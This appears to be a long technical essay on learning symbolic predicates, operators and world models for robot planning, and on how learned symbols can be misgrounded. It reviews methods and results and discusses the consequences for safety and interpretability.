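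One test used a simulated playroom with a light switch, a bell, a ball, two buttons and a toy monkey, described by 33 continuous numbers. The agent had 20 skills. Konidaris and colleagues constructed the symbols for this test by hand, and an off-the-shelf planner solved the symbolic version in a few milliseconds. In a later test, a physical robot learned its own symbols from three-dimensional camera data, map locations and joint angles. One symbol was true when a cupboard door was open, and the robot needed it to determine whether it could pick up the bottle inside.

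The learned symbol is an unnamed classifier over sensor data, and people recognise that it means, for example, "cupboard door open" by plotting the states it accepts. A more serious limitation for safety is that the vocabulary includes only distinctions that affect where skills start and end. If a reaching skill runs equally well whether or not somebody's hand is in the way, the method need not create a symbol for the hand. The theorem guarantees enough symbols to determine whether the robot can carry out a plan, but they may not be enough to determine whether the plan would hurt anyone.

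*Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) proposes that an agent repeatedly learn skills and derive symbols for them. Each round of skills builds on the symbols from the round before, producing a hierarchy that becomes more abstract at each level. To find out what a symbol near the top means, an inspector would have to trace it through all the levels below.

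### Predicates invented for faster planning

Silver and colleagues instead choose predicates by how quickly a planner finds working plans with them. Their program starts with 50 to 200 demonstrations, a few predicates that describe goals, a set of basic controllers such as "pick", and the numerical features of every object.

In the block-stacking environment, the goal predicates are `On` and `OnTable`. With these alone, the planner proposes stacking a block that the robot has not picked up. The program then adds a predicate equivalent to "the robot is holding this block". The new plans pick blocks up first, but they also pick up blocks that have others on top, so the program adds "nothing is above this block". The plans now clear the upper block away but have the robot hold two blocks at once, so the program adds "the hand is empty", and planning succeeds.

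The candidates come from a small grammar that allows a threshold on one feature, "not" and "for all". The program lists 200 candidates, starting with the simplest, and in each round adds whichever one most reduces the planning time. Measuring that time properly would mean training several neural networks for each set of candidates, so the program estimates it from the demonstrations. It searches for abstract plans and estimates the probability that a plan would work as

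(1 − ε) ε^|*d*|

where *d* is the difference in length between the plan and the demonstration, and ε is 0.00001. A plan of the same length gets a probability of almost 1, and a plan one step shorter gets about 0.00001. The reasoning is that the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so if the shorter plan had worked, the demonstrator would probably have used it.

The table shows the share of new tasks solved within ten seconds. Each of the ten runs had 50 tasks, with more objects and harder goals than in training.

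| Environment | Invented predicates | Hand-designed predicates | Goal predicates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing blocks along a line | 98.6% | 98.4% | 39.6% |
| Stacking blocks | 98.4% | 98.6% | 3.2% |
| Painting | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Tools | 96.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The invented predicates do about as well as the hand-designed ones. But the demonstrations came from a planner that used the hand-designed predicates, so human engineering still shaped the data. The experiments do not show how well the method would work with less orderly demonstrations from people.

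Silver and colleagues also compared their criterion with a more obvious one, choosing predicates that make the operators predict the demonstrations correctly. That method did much worse, which shows that a model can predict the recorded data accurately and still be poor for planning. It chose good predicates but stopped too early. In block stacking, the goal predicates and "holding" already predict every recorded step, so the method does not add "the hand is empty".

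The result is a set of short formulas that a person can understand with some effort. In the block-placing environment, one invented predicate is "for every target, this block does not cover it", which means "this block is not on a target". It became a precondition for picking up a block, and it helps because there is no use in moving a block that has already reached its target. Together with another invented predicate, it cut the average planning time to 0.006 seconds, from 0.045 seconds with the hand-designed predicates. But an inspector who read the precondition as a limit on what the robot can physically do would be wrong, since a robot that can lift a block off the table can presumably also lift it off a target.

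Later methods move away from the fixed grammar because it limits what the predicates can express. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) introduced the IVNTR system mentioned earlier. Its neural predicates are hard to read, but it handles complicated sensor data more flexibly because it needs no list of candidates. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) uses foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data, to help with the search. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) reverses the order that Konidaris and colleagues used. It first learns symbols from raw demonstrations, then uses them to divide each task into parts and learns a separate skill for each part.

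### Learning "open door" from three examples

Once the predicates exist, a program still has to learn the operators. Silver and colleagues use a procedure simple enough to carry out by hand in a few lines. Suppose a robot has opened a door three times, and the program has recorded which predicates held before each attempt.

| Example | True before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `at_door`, `door_closed`, `door_unlocked`, `light_on`, `holding_cup` | `door_open` becomes true, `door_closed` false |
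| 2 | `at_door`, `door_closed`, `door_unlocked`, `light_on`, `radio_on` | the same |
| 3 | `at_door`, `door_closed`, `door_unlocked`, `light_on` | the same |

The program first groups examples that used the same controller and produced the same changes. All three examples fall into one group, which yields one operator that makes `door_open` true and `door_closed` false. For the preconditions, the program keeps whatever was true before every example. This excludes the facts about the cup and the radio and leaves `at_door`, `door_closed`, `door_unlocked` and `light_on`.

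The light doesn't affect whether the door opens, and was on only because somebody recorded the examples during working hours. In a dark building, a planner using this operator will either rule out opening the door or send the robot to find a light switch first. This is a nuisance on an ordinary night, but it could be dangerous during a fire.

Checking the operator against the data does not reveal the mistake. Silver and colleagues prove that their procedure reproduces every recorded transition, and the false precondition passes this check because it was true in all of them. A single example of the door opening in the dark would remove the precondition. But a planner that uses the operator will never try the door in the dark, so the example has to come from a person or from deliberate exploration.

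More data helps if it is varied. Suppose 30 irrelevant predicates are each true 90% of the time, independently of one another. With three examples, each predicate has a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of being true in all of them, so about 22 would become false preconditions. With 20 examples there would be between three and four, and with 50 most likely none. But if all 50 recordings took place in daylight, `light_on` would still be a false precondition. An advantage of the symbolic format is that an engineer who reads the finished operator can spot `light_on` at once, though this would not work for an invented predicate called `P7`.

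### Rules from logic programming

The opposite approach is to start with a rule that is too general and add conditions when it fails. Xu and Fekri (2021) learn their operators this way in *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming*. *Inductive logic programming* searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Here the positive examples are the agent's successful attempts at a subgoal, and the negative examples are its failed attempts.

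In their first environment, a robot moves through a grid of sixteen rooms, some of which contain keys, while some corridors are locked. The most general rule is that the robot reaches a room whenever it tries to. If the robot then fails to enter a room, the program replaces the rule with more specific versions, each with an extra condition or with one variable changed. It adjusts numerical weights on the candidate rules until their combined predictions match the recorded attempts. Two of the resulting rules were:

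- `ReachRoom(Y) ← CurAct(X,Y), Connect(X,Y)`
- `ReachRoom(Y) ← CurAct(X,Y), Lock(X,Y,C), hasKeyColor(C)`

The arrow means "if", and `CurAct(X,Y)` means that the robot is in room X and is trying to get to room Y. So the robot reaches Y if an open corridor connects the rooms, or if it has a key that matches the lock's colour.

This approach would make a different mistake on the three door examples. All three attempts succeeded, so the program would have no reason to add a condition and would conclude that the robot can open the door at any time. The difference matters to a safety engineer because a missing precondition allows plans that fail, whereas an unnecessary one rules out plans that would have worked. A missing precondition is easier to discover because the robot only has to attempt the action, but the attempt has to fail to reveal it.

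The learned rules speed up training because the upper level can practise on them as well as in the real environment. Xu and Fekri report that their system's data efficiency in the rooms was about 40% better than that of an ordinary hierarchical learner. It was also about 30% better than that of SDRL, a system with a symbolic planner, after they had removed all of SDRL's prior knowledge of state transitions. In their second environment, a simulated robot had to visit coloured circles in an unknown order. The program learned, for example, that yellow requires an earlier visit to red, and training was again about 40% faster.

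Xu and Fekri state that interpretability follows automatically because logical rules are readable, but they did not test whether people understand the rules. The rules above are clear, partly because experts chose the predicates and the environment supplied their truth values, so there was no concept extractor to introduce errors. The rules can still mislead, because the robot can hold only one key at a time and none of the learned rules in the paper includes this limit. Someone who relied on them might expect the robot to collect both keys before going to the locks.

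### Codes learned from images

A program can also create symbols without being given skills, a human vocabulary or demonstrations of whole tasks. The best-known example is LatPlan, which Asai and Fukunaga introduced in 2018. It trains a network to compress an image into a short string of bits and to reconstruct the image from those bits. From pairs of images taken before and after an action, it learns how the bits change. A conventional planner then searches for a path from the bits of the present image to those of the goal image, and the network turns the plan back into images. Asai and Fukunaga tested it on puzzles such as sliding tiles.

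People can follow the pictures, but the operators are harder to understand. A rule such as "if bit 4 is on and bit 17 is off, bit 9 turns on" is explicit, but it doesn't tell a reader what the bits mean. To find out, someone has to flip one bit at a time and see how the reconstructed image changes, or compare the bits with labelled images. The training does not require each bit to stand for one thing that a person would name.

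The criterion for choosing the bits is also a weakness in planning. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* argues that a later version of LatPlan, which learns relations between objects, works only where actions do not take objects as arguments, because its training rewards accurate reconstruction and not efficient planning. It would not be able to handle an operator such as "pick up block X".

### World models written as programs

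Large language models are another source, since they can write a world model as computer code. The code takes a state and an action and returns the next state. A test program runs it on recorded transitions, and if a prediction is wrong, the language model receives the error and revises the code.

WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) builds a Python program in this way while the agent explores, and was tested mainly on grid games. PoE-World (Piriyakulkij and colleagues, 2025) has the language model write many small programs, each covering one regularity, and learns how much weight to give each. This let it model the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from little data. Ahmed and colleagues (2025) combine both levels of planning. People supply general abstract operators, and a language model writes the detailed transition program for each game.

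Code with sensible variable names is about as readable as hand-written rules, at least for programmers. A language model also has background knowledge that the intersection method lacks. Given the three door examples, it would probably leave out the light, because it has processed many descriptions of doors. That knowledge can mislead it when a door is unusual, for instance one that unlocks only while the lights are on. All the recorded transitions took place with the light on, so they would not show whether including the light or leaving it out is the mistake.

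### Symbols added to a neural world model

The last approach makes only a small part of the world model symbolic and leaves the rest neural. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) modifies DreamerV3, a system that learns to predict future images and rewards and then trains its policy on imagined experience. In the original DreamerV3, a network predicts the reward directly from the model's internal state. This ties the prediction to the training task, so the network must relearn what counts as success when the goal moves.

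Tamassia and colleagues insert a few symbols between the internal state and the reward. A network first predicts a probability for each value of the symbols, such as the agent's row and column. A reward function that a person has written then uses these symbols and nothing else. If *h* and *z* make up the internal state, *s* is a combination of symbol values and *r* is the reward, then

p(*r* | *z*, *h*) = Σₛ p(*r* | *s*) p(*s* | *z*, *h*)

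Suppose the goal is in column 7 and row 3, and the network gives these values probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If it treats row and column as independent, the predicted probability of success is 0.72. A person can set a new goal by changing the two coordinates in the reward function, without changing the networks. "Zero-shot" here means that the agent gets no practice in the new task.

The tests used four-room environments, two flat and two three-dimensional, and the box-pushing game Sokoban. In the four-room environments, the goal was always in the top right room during training and in the opposite corner for the new task. Tamassia and colleagues trained models with correct symbol values for every state, for only a few places such as room centres, or for no states. With a planner and no further training, the fully labelled models solved 75.6% of the new tasks and the partly labelled ones 69.6%.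 The same planner solved 79.3% with a perfect simulator, so most failures came from the limited search rather than the learned model. None of the labelled models ever solved the hardest task in the larger three-dimensional environment.

The advantage was clearer when the agent could train a new policy purely in imagination. The fully labelled models adapted almost immediately to all five tasks. Although DreamerV3 received old experience with the new rewards filled in, it failed on four of the tasks and adapted to the smallest grid only when its entire world model could change. These results come from three training runs per environment.

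Very little of this system is readable. In the four-room environments, a person can see where the model expects the agent to be, but not which way it expects the agent to face. That direction matters for control, but it stays in the neural part, as do the rules for how positions change. An operator could add a penalty for a forbidden area without retraining if coordinates are enough to describe the area, but could not penalize coming close to a person unless the vocabulary already included people.

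The symbols must also have the right values. A network trained with a single goal and no labels can mix up all the positions other than the goal and still predict every reward correctly. If someone then moves the goal to row 3, column 7, they may be rewarding the agent for standing somewhere else.

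## Do the learned symbols mean what their names say?

A network that mixes up positions but still predicts every reward is one case of the more general *symbol grounding problem*, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990. He asked how the symbols in a formal system can mean anything by themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them. He gave the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters. Planning rules are like that dictionary because they relate `door_open` to `in_goal_room` but neither of them to a door. Only the concept extractor can supply that link. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happens when the extractor has to learn the link indirectly.

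### A car that stops for the wrong reason

Labelling every predicate in every picture is expensive, so people usually label only the outcome, such as whether the car should stop. Training then adjusts the concept extractor until the rules produce the right outcomes. Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger of training this way with a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam pictures, using the rule that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light and may go otherwise.

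Suppose the extractor learns to report `red_light` for both red lights and pedestrians, and never reports `pedestrian`. The last two columns of the table show what happens if engineers reuse it in an ambulance, which in an emergency may drive through a red light but must still stop for pedestrians.

| In the picture | Faulty extractor reports | Car, correct action | Car, actual action | Ambulance, correct action | Ambulance, actual action |
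|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | nothing | go | go | go | go |
| Red light | `red_light` | stop | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | `red_light` | stop | stop | stop | **go** |
| Both | `red_light` | stop | stop | stop | **go** |

The car always takes the right action, but when it stops for a pedestrian, its explanation would be that the light is red. This correctly names the symbol that triggered the rule but is false about the street. Marconato and colleagues point out that the error is harmless if people need only the right action and the rule never changes. It becomes a problem when somebody reads the explanation, changes the rule or tries to prove something about pedestrians.

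### Why perfect data cannot reveal the error

Let *g* stand for the true values of all predicates in a situation. The function α gives the values that the extractor reports, and β gives the action that follows from a set of values under the rules. A correct extractor has α(*g*) = *g* for every situation. Marconato and colleagues call α a reasoning shortcut if it meets these conditions:

- α(*g*) ≠ *g* for at least one situation.
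- β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every situation that occurs in the training data.
- The network is capable of learning α.

In the full definition, α can also return probabilities instead of fixed values.

Testing the car on another picture means comparing β(α(*g*)) with β(*g*), which agree by definition, so a larger test set would not reveal a difference. The four rows of the table cover every combination of pedestrian and red light with correct action labels, so the problem can't come from missing cases or noisy labels.

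Training has the same limitation. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the extractor gives `red_light` a probability of 0.9 and `pedestrian` 0.2. If the two are independent, the probability of having to stop is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Swapping the two numbers also gives 0.92, so the training procedure does not favor the correct assignment.

Three of the four situations require the car to stop, and an extractor can report each of them as any of the three without changing the action. It has to report a clear road as clear. Training would therefore accept 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 = 27 groundings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. In general, *M* situations with the same outcome multiply the count by *M* to the power *M*. With four kinds of obstacle instead of two, 15 situations require a stop, and the count exceeds 10¹⁷.

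These figures are counts of the wrong groundings that fit the data, not estimates of how likely a network is to learn one. Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to gauge how often systems learn such shortcuts in real applications, but they cite many benchmarks on which systems trained in the standard way do.

### Four causes

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the knowledge, the training data, the loss and the model class. Changing any of these changes the number of wrong groundings.

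The *knowledge* causes ambiguity when it gives several situations the same outcome. If every combination of predicates led to a different action, only the correct grounding would remain possible. Useful rules seldom assign actions that way, because a rule such as "stop for any obstacle" is meant to treat many situations alike.

Gaps in the training data can add to the ambiguity. If no training picture shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the extractor may report that combination as anything, including a clear road, and the number of shortcuts rises from 26 to 35. The nine extra shortcuts would send the car past the red light and into the pedestrian. Complete data would remove those nine but leave the original 26.

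The *loss*, the number that training is designed to reduce, usually measures only whether the outcome is right. An extra term in the loss can penalise some wrong groundings.

The *model class* is the set of functions that the network can represent. Consider two handwritten bits and a label that tells whether they differ. A network that reads both bits together can learn 16 groundings that always give the right label, 15 of which are shortcuts. If the same small network has to read each bit separately, the only shortcut left is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Restricting the network helps here, but it requires inputs that come in separate pieces.

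### When the correct grounding is the only solution

Neurosymbolic frameworks all have the same deterministic shortcuts, meaning those in which α returns fixed values, so switching frameworks does not remove them. They differ in how they handle uncertain predicates, but once the extractor is certain, they all derive the same outcome from the same rules.

The main positive result that Marconato and colleagues review is that when a task has no deterministic shortcuts, every extractor that fits the outcome labels perfectly must be correct. The result requires the framework to satisfy *extremality*, which means that spreading probability over two sets of predicates with different outcomes never makes the system more confident in its answer than committing to one of them. Frameworks based on probabilistic logic satisfy this condition. Without it, a network might avoid every deterministic shortcut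 and still settle on a mixture of wrong groundings.

Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that if several situations share an outcome and the network is unrestricted, there is always an extractor with no error on the outcomes and an arbitrarily large error on the predicates. High accuracy on the task therefore does not limit how wrong the symbols can be.

Restricting the network makes a guarantee possible from a finite amount of data. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) studied tasks in which one network reads *k* inputs separately, such as two digits whose sum is known. Their guarantee requires that *k* copies of one symbol never give the same outcome as *k* copies of another. Addition meets this requirement, because 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 differ. The task with two differing bits does not, because 0 and 0 give the same label as 1 and 1. When the requirement holds, the error on the symbols is at most proportional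 to the *k*-th root of the error on the outcomes. For two digits and a constant of 1, an outcome error of 1% permits a symbol error of 10%. An assessor who needs reliable symbols therefore has to demand much higher accuracy on the outcomes than the application might require.

### Checking the rules before training

Since ambiguity depends largely on the rules, a program can look for it before anyone trains a network. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the question as the problem of finding every assignment of names that satisfies the constraints.

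In the main example, a network has four outputs, A, B, C and D, which should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The constraints are that A + D = 3, B + C = 3, and no two outputs share a digit. A can be any of the four digits, and its value determines D. The two remaining digits also add up to 3, so B and C can take them in either order. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 assignments that satisfy the constraints, seven of which are wrong.

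If B is known to be 1, then C must be 2, and A and D can be 0 and 3 or 3 and 0, so two assignments remain. The paper's introduction gives this number as 4, but its worked example gives 2. Four would be right only if outputs could share a digit, in which case there would have been 16 assignments at the start instead of 8. Fixing A as well leaves only one assignment.

A shorter but incomplete version of the check is to exchange each pair of digits and see whether the constraints still hold. A set of rules passes if every exchange breaks the constraints. Takemura and colleagues prove that every unambiguous set passes, but some ambiguous ones do too. For example, suppose there are three outputs, each of which must be one more than the one before, with 0 following 2. The assignments 0, 1, 2; 1, 2, 0; and 2, 0, 1 all work, but no exchange of two digits turns one into another.

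Their complete check works as follows:

1. An engineer writes down the constraints and the intended assignment.
2. The program confirms that the intended assignment satisfies the constraints. If it doesn't, the rules themselves contain a mistake.
3. The program excludes the intended assignment and searches for any other that fits.
4. If it finds none, the rules determine the names uniquely. Otherwise it lists the alternatives.

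The search uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming designed to list all solutions to a set of constraints. A repair program can then take one wrong assignment, fix one output on which it differs from the intended assignment, and run the check again.

Deciding whether the rules are unambiguous is coNP-complete, so it is hard in the worst case. A single alternative proves ambiguity and can be checked quickly, but no known method can always rule out alternatives efficiently. Counting the alternatives is #P-complete, which is thought to be harder still, and finding the smallest repair from a given list of possible fixes is NP-hard.

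Takemura and colleagues ran the search on eight benchmark tasks, with a limit of 10,000 alternatives. Each search took about half a second or less. In the four arithmetic tasks, it found between 1 and 35 wrong assignments when outputs could share a name, and at most one when they could not. In both driving tasks, it reached the limit whether or not outputs could share a name. The driving figures probably overstate the ambiguity, because the constraints came from only a handful of artificial examples rather than a full training set.

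The repairs are less encouraging. For BDD-OIA, the program had to fix all 21 outputs, so the rules saved no labelling. For the other driving task, the repair failed even after 100 rounds. This is odd, because each round fixes another output and there are only 21. The failure may therefore come from the implementation rather than the difficulty of the task.

Whether a task is judged "unambiguous" also depends on whether two outputs may share a name. One of the arithmetic tasks has only one correct assignment if sharing is ruled out, but two more if it is allowed. In one of the extra assignments, the network reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, yet still gets every sum in the training data right. The faulty car extractor makes the same kind of mistake when it uses `red_light` for two different things. A check limited to one-to-one assignments would miss such mistakes, so it is enough only if something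 in the training prevents the network from merging concepts.

### What the remedies cost

The table compares remedies for the driving example, using the same counting method as before and assuming that the training data contain all four situations.

| Remedy | Cost | Wrong groundings left (of 26) | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for both predicates | People label both in every kind of situation | 0 | Errors in new surroundings |
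| Labels for `red_light` only | Half as many labels | 3 | `pedestrian` may be wrong when the light is red |
| A second task: emergency driving | Data with correct actions for an ambulance | 3 | `red_light` may be wrong when a pedestrian is present |
| Reconstruction | Another network, which rebuilds the picture from the symbols | 5 | Names may be exchanged |
| Entropy term | Almost nothing | 26 | A confident wrong grounding |
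| Ensemble that reports disagreement | Several networks instead of one | 26 | Nothing is corrected |

*Concept labels* are the most direct remedy, but labelling only some predicates can leave the safety-critical ones uncertain. With labels for `red_light` alone, the extractor may still overlook a pedestrian at a red light, and the ambulance would then drive on. Data from *several tasks* leave the same number of wrong groundings, but `pedestrian` is correct in all of them, so the ambulance always stops for people. The number of remaining shortcuts is therefore a poor measure of danger. Engineers have to check that the predicates used in the safety rules are correct.

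*Reconstruction* requires the symbols to contain enough information to rebuild the picture. The extractor then has to give different outputs for different situations, so it can no longer output `red_light` for everything. It can still swap `red_light` and `pedestrian` consistently, because the second network learns to draw a person whenever it receives `red_light`. The count of 5 also assumes that information about the pedestrian reaches the second network only through the predicates. To rebuild a real picture, though, the network needs colours, textures and backgrounds as well, and these could easily contain information about the pedestrian.

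*Entropy terms* discourage the network from becoming too certain. Tamassia and colleagues use one when labels exist for only a few places. Without it, their network might report one of those labelled places wherever the agent is, and the agent would later receive a reward in the wrong place. The term makes this less likely, but it cannot be used to distinguish correct names from swapped names that the network assigns with equal confidence.

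Marconato and colleagues also list *prototypes*, which are a few labelled examples of each predicate. The network compares new pictures with these examples, an approach that needs far fewer labels than full supervision. It works better when the examples resemble the pictures the system later receives, so a few daytime photographs of pedestrians may be little help at night.

The last approach leaves the ambiguity in place and tries to make it visible. BEARS, from 2024, trains several extractors that all fit the data but differ on the predicates where possible. If half of them output `red_light` and the other half `pedestrian`, the system can give full probability to having to stop while leaving the reason uncertain. A single extractor that treats its predicates as independent cannot represent this. With 0.5 for each predicate, it assigns a probability of 0.25 to a clear road and only 0.75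 to having to stop. As Takemura and colleagues note, van Krieken and colleagues showed in 2025 that this common independence assumption prevents systems from properly representing the uncertainty their shortcuts create. Even a good warning is useful only if somebody has decided how the machine should respond, for instance by slowing down or asking for help.

Marconato and colleagues say that designing effective remedies that do not require extensive labelling remains an open problem. An alternative is to supply more knowledge instead of labels.

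### Concept-Grounded World Models

The Concept-Grounded World Models that Andreoni and colleagues tested on Two Rooms are close to the most extreme form of this alternative. For each training episode, the system receives the images, the actions and three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent ever reached the goal, whether it ever stepped on lava, and whether the door ever opened. From this, without labels for any individual cell, the encoder (their concept extractor) has to learn the values of 810 statements per image.

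The encoder divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, one for each cell of the grid. The same small network examines every block separately and gives each of the six concepts a value between 0 and 1. The predictor then applies the fixed, hand-written temporal rules to calculate the next state. Training minimises the sum of four terms:

- The *specification loss* compares the three episode labels with what the encoder's outputs imply about the whole episode.
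- The *constraint loss* penalises violations of sixteen rules that hold in every episode, such as "there is exactly one agent".
- The *prediction loss* compares the state that the fixed rules predict with the state that the encoder reports for the next image.
- The *entropy term* penalises values close to 0 or 1 early on. It fades to nothing during the first half of training.

Together these terms can locate lava without a label for any cell. If an episode has the label "stepped on lava", the specification loss pushes the encoder to place the agent and lava in the same cell at some point. A constraint allows this only at the last step. The movement rules and the recorded actions connect the agent's positions over time. If the agent's last move was east, another constraint requires lava in the cell just east of its previous position. Every other move shows that the cell the agent tried to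 enter contains no lava.

Training can also satisfy such constraints in an unhelpful way. One constraint is, roughly, that if the agent tries to move east and stays where it is, the cell to the east is a wall. The encoder can satisfy this rule by reporting a wall, but also by reporting that the agent was not there. An encoder that never reports an agent anywhere satisfies every rule of this form. Andreoni and colleagues therefore block the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights, from passing through the "if" part. The agent's reported position then serves as evidence about the wall, and the wall rule cannot change it.

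The tests compared the system with LeWorldModel and NeSy-MM. LeWorldModel is purely neural and learns its own internal description of the state. NeSy-MM is neurosymbolic and received the same concepts, rules and labels as the system, but it samples definite states and checks the rules on those instead of working with degrees of truth. The table gives the average F1 score over all concepts in the full version of Two Rooms, after training on 3,200 episodes. F1 combines the share of reported facts that are true with the share of true facts that are reported, and a perfect score is 1.

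| | From an image | After 40 imagined steps |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-Grounded World Model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the same, without the entropy term | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| the same, without blocked gradients | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| the same, taking minimums instead of products | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| LeWorldModel | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| NeSy-MM | 0.78 | 0.75 |

With only 50 episodes, the complete system still scored 0.98. LeWorldModel scored perfectly on single images, but its internal state has no named concepts. Andreoni and colleagues had to train a separate program to read the concepts from that state, using the true value of every cell in up to 300 episodes. The neural model therefore contains the information, but extracting it required labels that the neurosymbolic system does not use.

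The poor scores in the middle of the table have a different cause from the car's faulty extractor. In Ice Slider, a second game in which the agent slides until it hits a rock or the edge, seven of ten runs without the entropy term satisfied the constraints, and all seven grounded the concepts perfectly. The other three got stuck and left constraints violated. An engineer could have spotted these three runs from the training loss alone, whereas a reasoning shortcut is not visible in the loss. NeSy-MM's result also indicates that training may not find the right grounding even when the knowledge is sufficient to determine it.

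To plan, the system encodes only the first image of an episode. It then predicts the rest of the episode with its rules and adjusts a whole sequence of actions until the statement "the agent eventually reaches the goal" is as true as possible. The success rates below are for the better of its two planning methods.

| | Concept-Grounded World Model | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms without lava | 100% | 38% |
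| Two Rooms, door opens and closes repeatedly | 95% | 7% |
| Ice Slider, at most 20 moves | 100% | 69% |
| Ice Slider, only as many moves as the shortest solution | 100% | 4% |

The system solved 96% of the tasks with lava, and 88% when there was three times as much lava as in training. These failures probably come from the search, because the grounding was almost perfect and most of the failures occur on tasks that need long plans. NeSy-MM has no planner, so it has no planning result.

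LeWorldModel had the advantage of receiving a reward signal at every training step and a new image after every five actions. But the Concept-Grounded World Model had the exact rules of the game, including the new rules for the changed door, while LeWorldModel had to learn the original rules from examples and received no information about the change. The planning results therefore mostly measure the value of knowing the rules. The grounding results matter more here because they show that three labels per episode can be enough for grounding.

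They can be enough under the strong assumptions that the rules are complete and exact, nothing happens by chance and nothing is hidden from view. The system also has only one level of control, with moves of a single cell or a single slide, so the tests do not show whether the grounding would hold if a learned skill did something unexpected on the way. The encoder also benefits from a restricted model class. It examines each cell separately, using cell boundaries that are given in advance, and a warehouse camera provides no such grid. Andreoni and colleagues suggest learning missing rules from data, but they warn that weaker knowledge may bring reasoning shortcuts back.

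### Do pretrained vision-language models solve the problem?

A vision-language model trained on a very large number of captioned pictures seems to avoid the difficulty. An engineer can ask it whether a picture contains a pedestrian. The model learned the word from captions rather than from the rule for stopping, so it no longer matters that the rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, described earlier, relies on such a model.

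This removes an ambiguity that no test of the outcomes could detect and leaves an error rate that people can measure. That is an improvement, but the error rate has to be very low. Suppose a planner uses 30 predicates and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The whole state is then correct about 74% of the time. With 95% accuracy per predicate, it is correct only about 21% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and many would not affect the plan, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

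Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter. If one picture in a hundred contains a pedestrian, a model that never detects pedestrians is right 99% of the time. For safety, the relevant figure is how often the model misses a pedestrian, measured with the cameras and lighting of the place where the machine will work.

Further training can bring the original problem back. If engineers fine-tune the model using only the correct actions, the same 26 wrong groundings are again compatible with the loss. Training starts close to the correct grounding and may well stay there, and Marconato and colleagues mention that researchers have derived bounds on the risk for pretrained extractors. But a perfect score on the actions does not confirm that the grounding is still correct, so the engineers would have to test the predicates again after every round of training.

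Even a model that applies words exactly as people do may apply them differently from the planner. In an earlier example, `DoorClosed` was true when the door's angle was below two degrees. Most people would also call a door closed at three degrees, and the model might classify it that way too. This difference doesn't matter if the robot only has to drive past the door, but it does if the door is supposed to keep people away from a moving arm.

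## What can people learn from reading the symbolic level?

If every predicate is grounded correctly, people can learn from the symbolic level what the system was trying to do and why it chose a particular step, but not why a skill produced the movement it did. In some systems, the symbolic level also contains little to read.

A 2024 survey of interpretable reinforcement learning by Glanois and colleagues distinguishes interpretable inputs, interpretable models and interpretable decisions. In the systems described here, the inputs are the predicates, the model is the symbolic world model, and the decisions are the plans or rules that select the next skill. A system can have one of these without the others. Tamassia and colleagues' modified DreamerV3 has a few readable inputs and a readable reward, but the rest of its world model is neural. Murari and colleagues' agent learned using logical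 rules, but a neural network makes all its decisions.

### Which part answers which question

Suppose a robot is clearing a desk and knocks a block onto the floor. The table lists what an investigator might ask.

| Question | Where the answer is | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| What was the robot trying to do? | Plan | Yes |
| Why this step and not another? | Rules and predicate values | Yes |
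| Which rule would have prevented the step? | Rules | Yes |
| Why did it count the block as "in the bin"? | Concept extractor | Only the value, not the reason |
| Why did the arm take that path? | Skill | Only the movements |
| Would it happen again from a slightly different position? | Rules and skill together | Only whether it would choose the same step |

*Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) describes such a robot, built in simulation. A STRIPS planner lists steps such as "pick red" and "put red in bin", and a neural policy carries them out. With four blocks, the plan has eight steps. A person can read it beforehand, insert a step, change the order or take over some of the blocks. The robot completed at least 90% of attempts on each of eight tasks.

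In the same experiments, one policy failed in a way that nobody could have found by reading its goal. Prakash and colleagues had trained it without a planner, for comparison, and gave it the goal as predicates. It moved two blocks apart in 80% of attempts, but it had learned to do so by knocking one off the table. The goal was for `close` to be false, and `close` is false when one block is on the floor. The version with the planner lifted the block gently, but its subgoals use the same predicates, so they do not guarantee gentle handling.

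### Readable models and readable formats

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should use models that are readable by design, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. A separate explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. A *faithful explanation* has to state what caused the behaviour. A plan is a faithful explanation of which skill ran, because the program executed that plan, while a description added later may only sound plausible.

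Zachary Lipton pointed out in 2018 that a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network. He distinguished the work of reproducing one decision by hand from the work of reading the entire model. These can differ a lot because a single decision follows only one path through a tree, so it may take four comparisons in a tree that fills ten pages.

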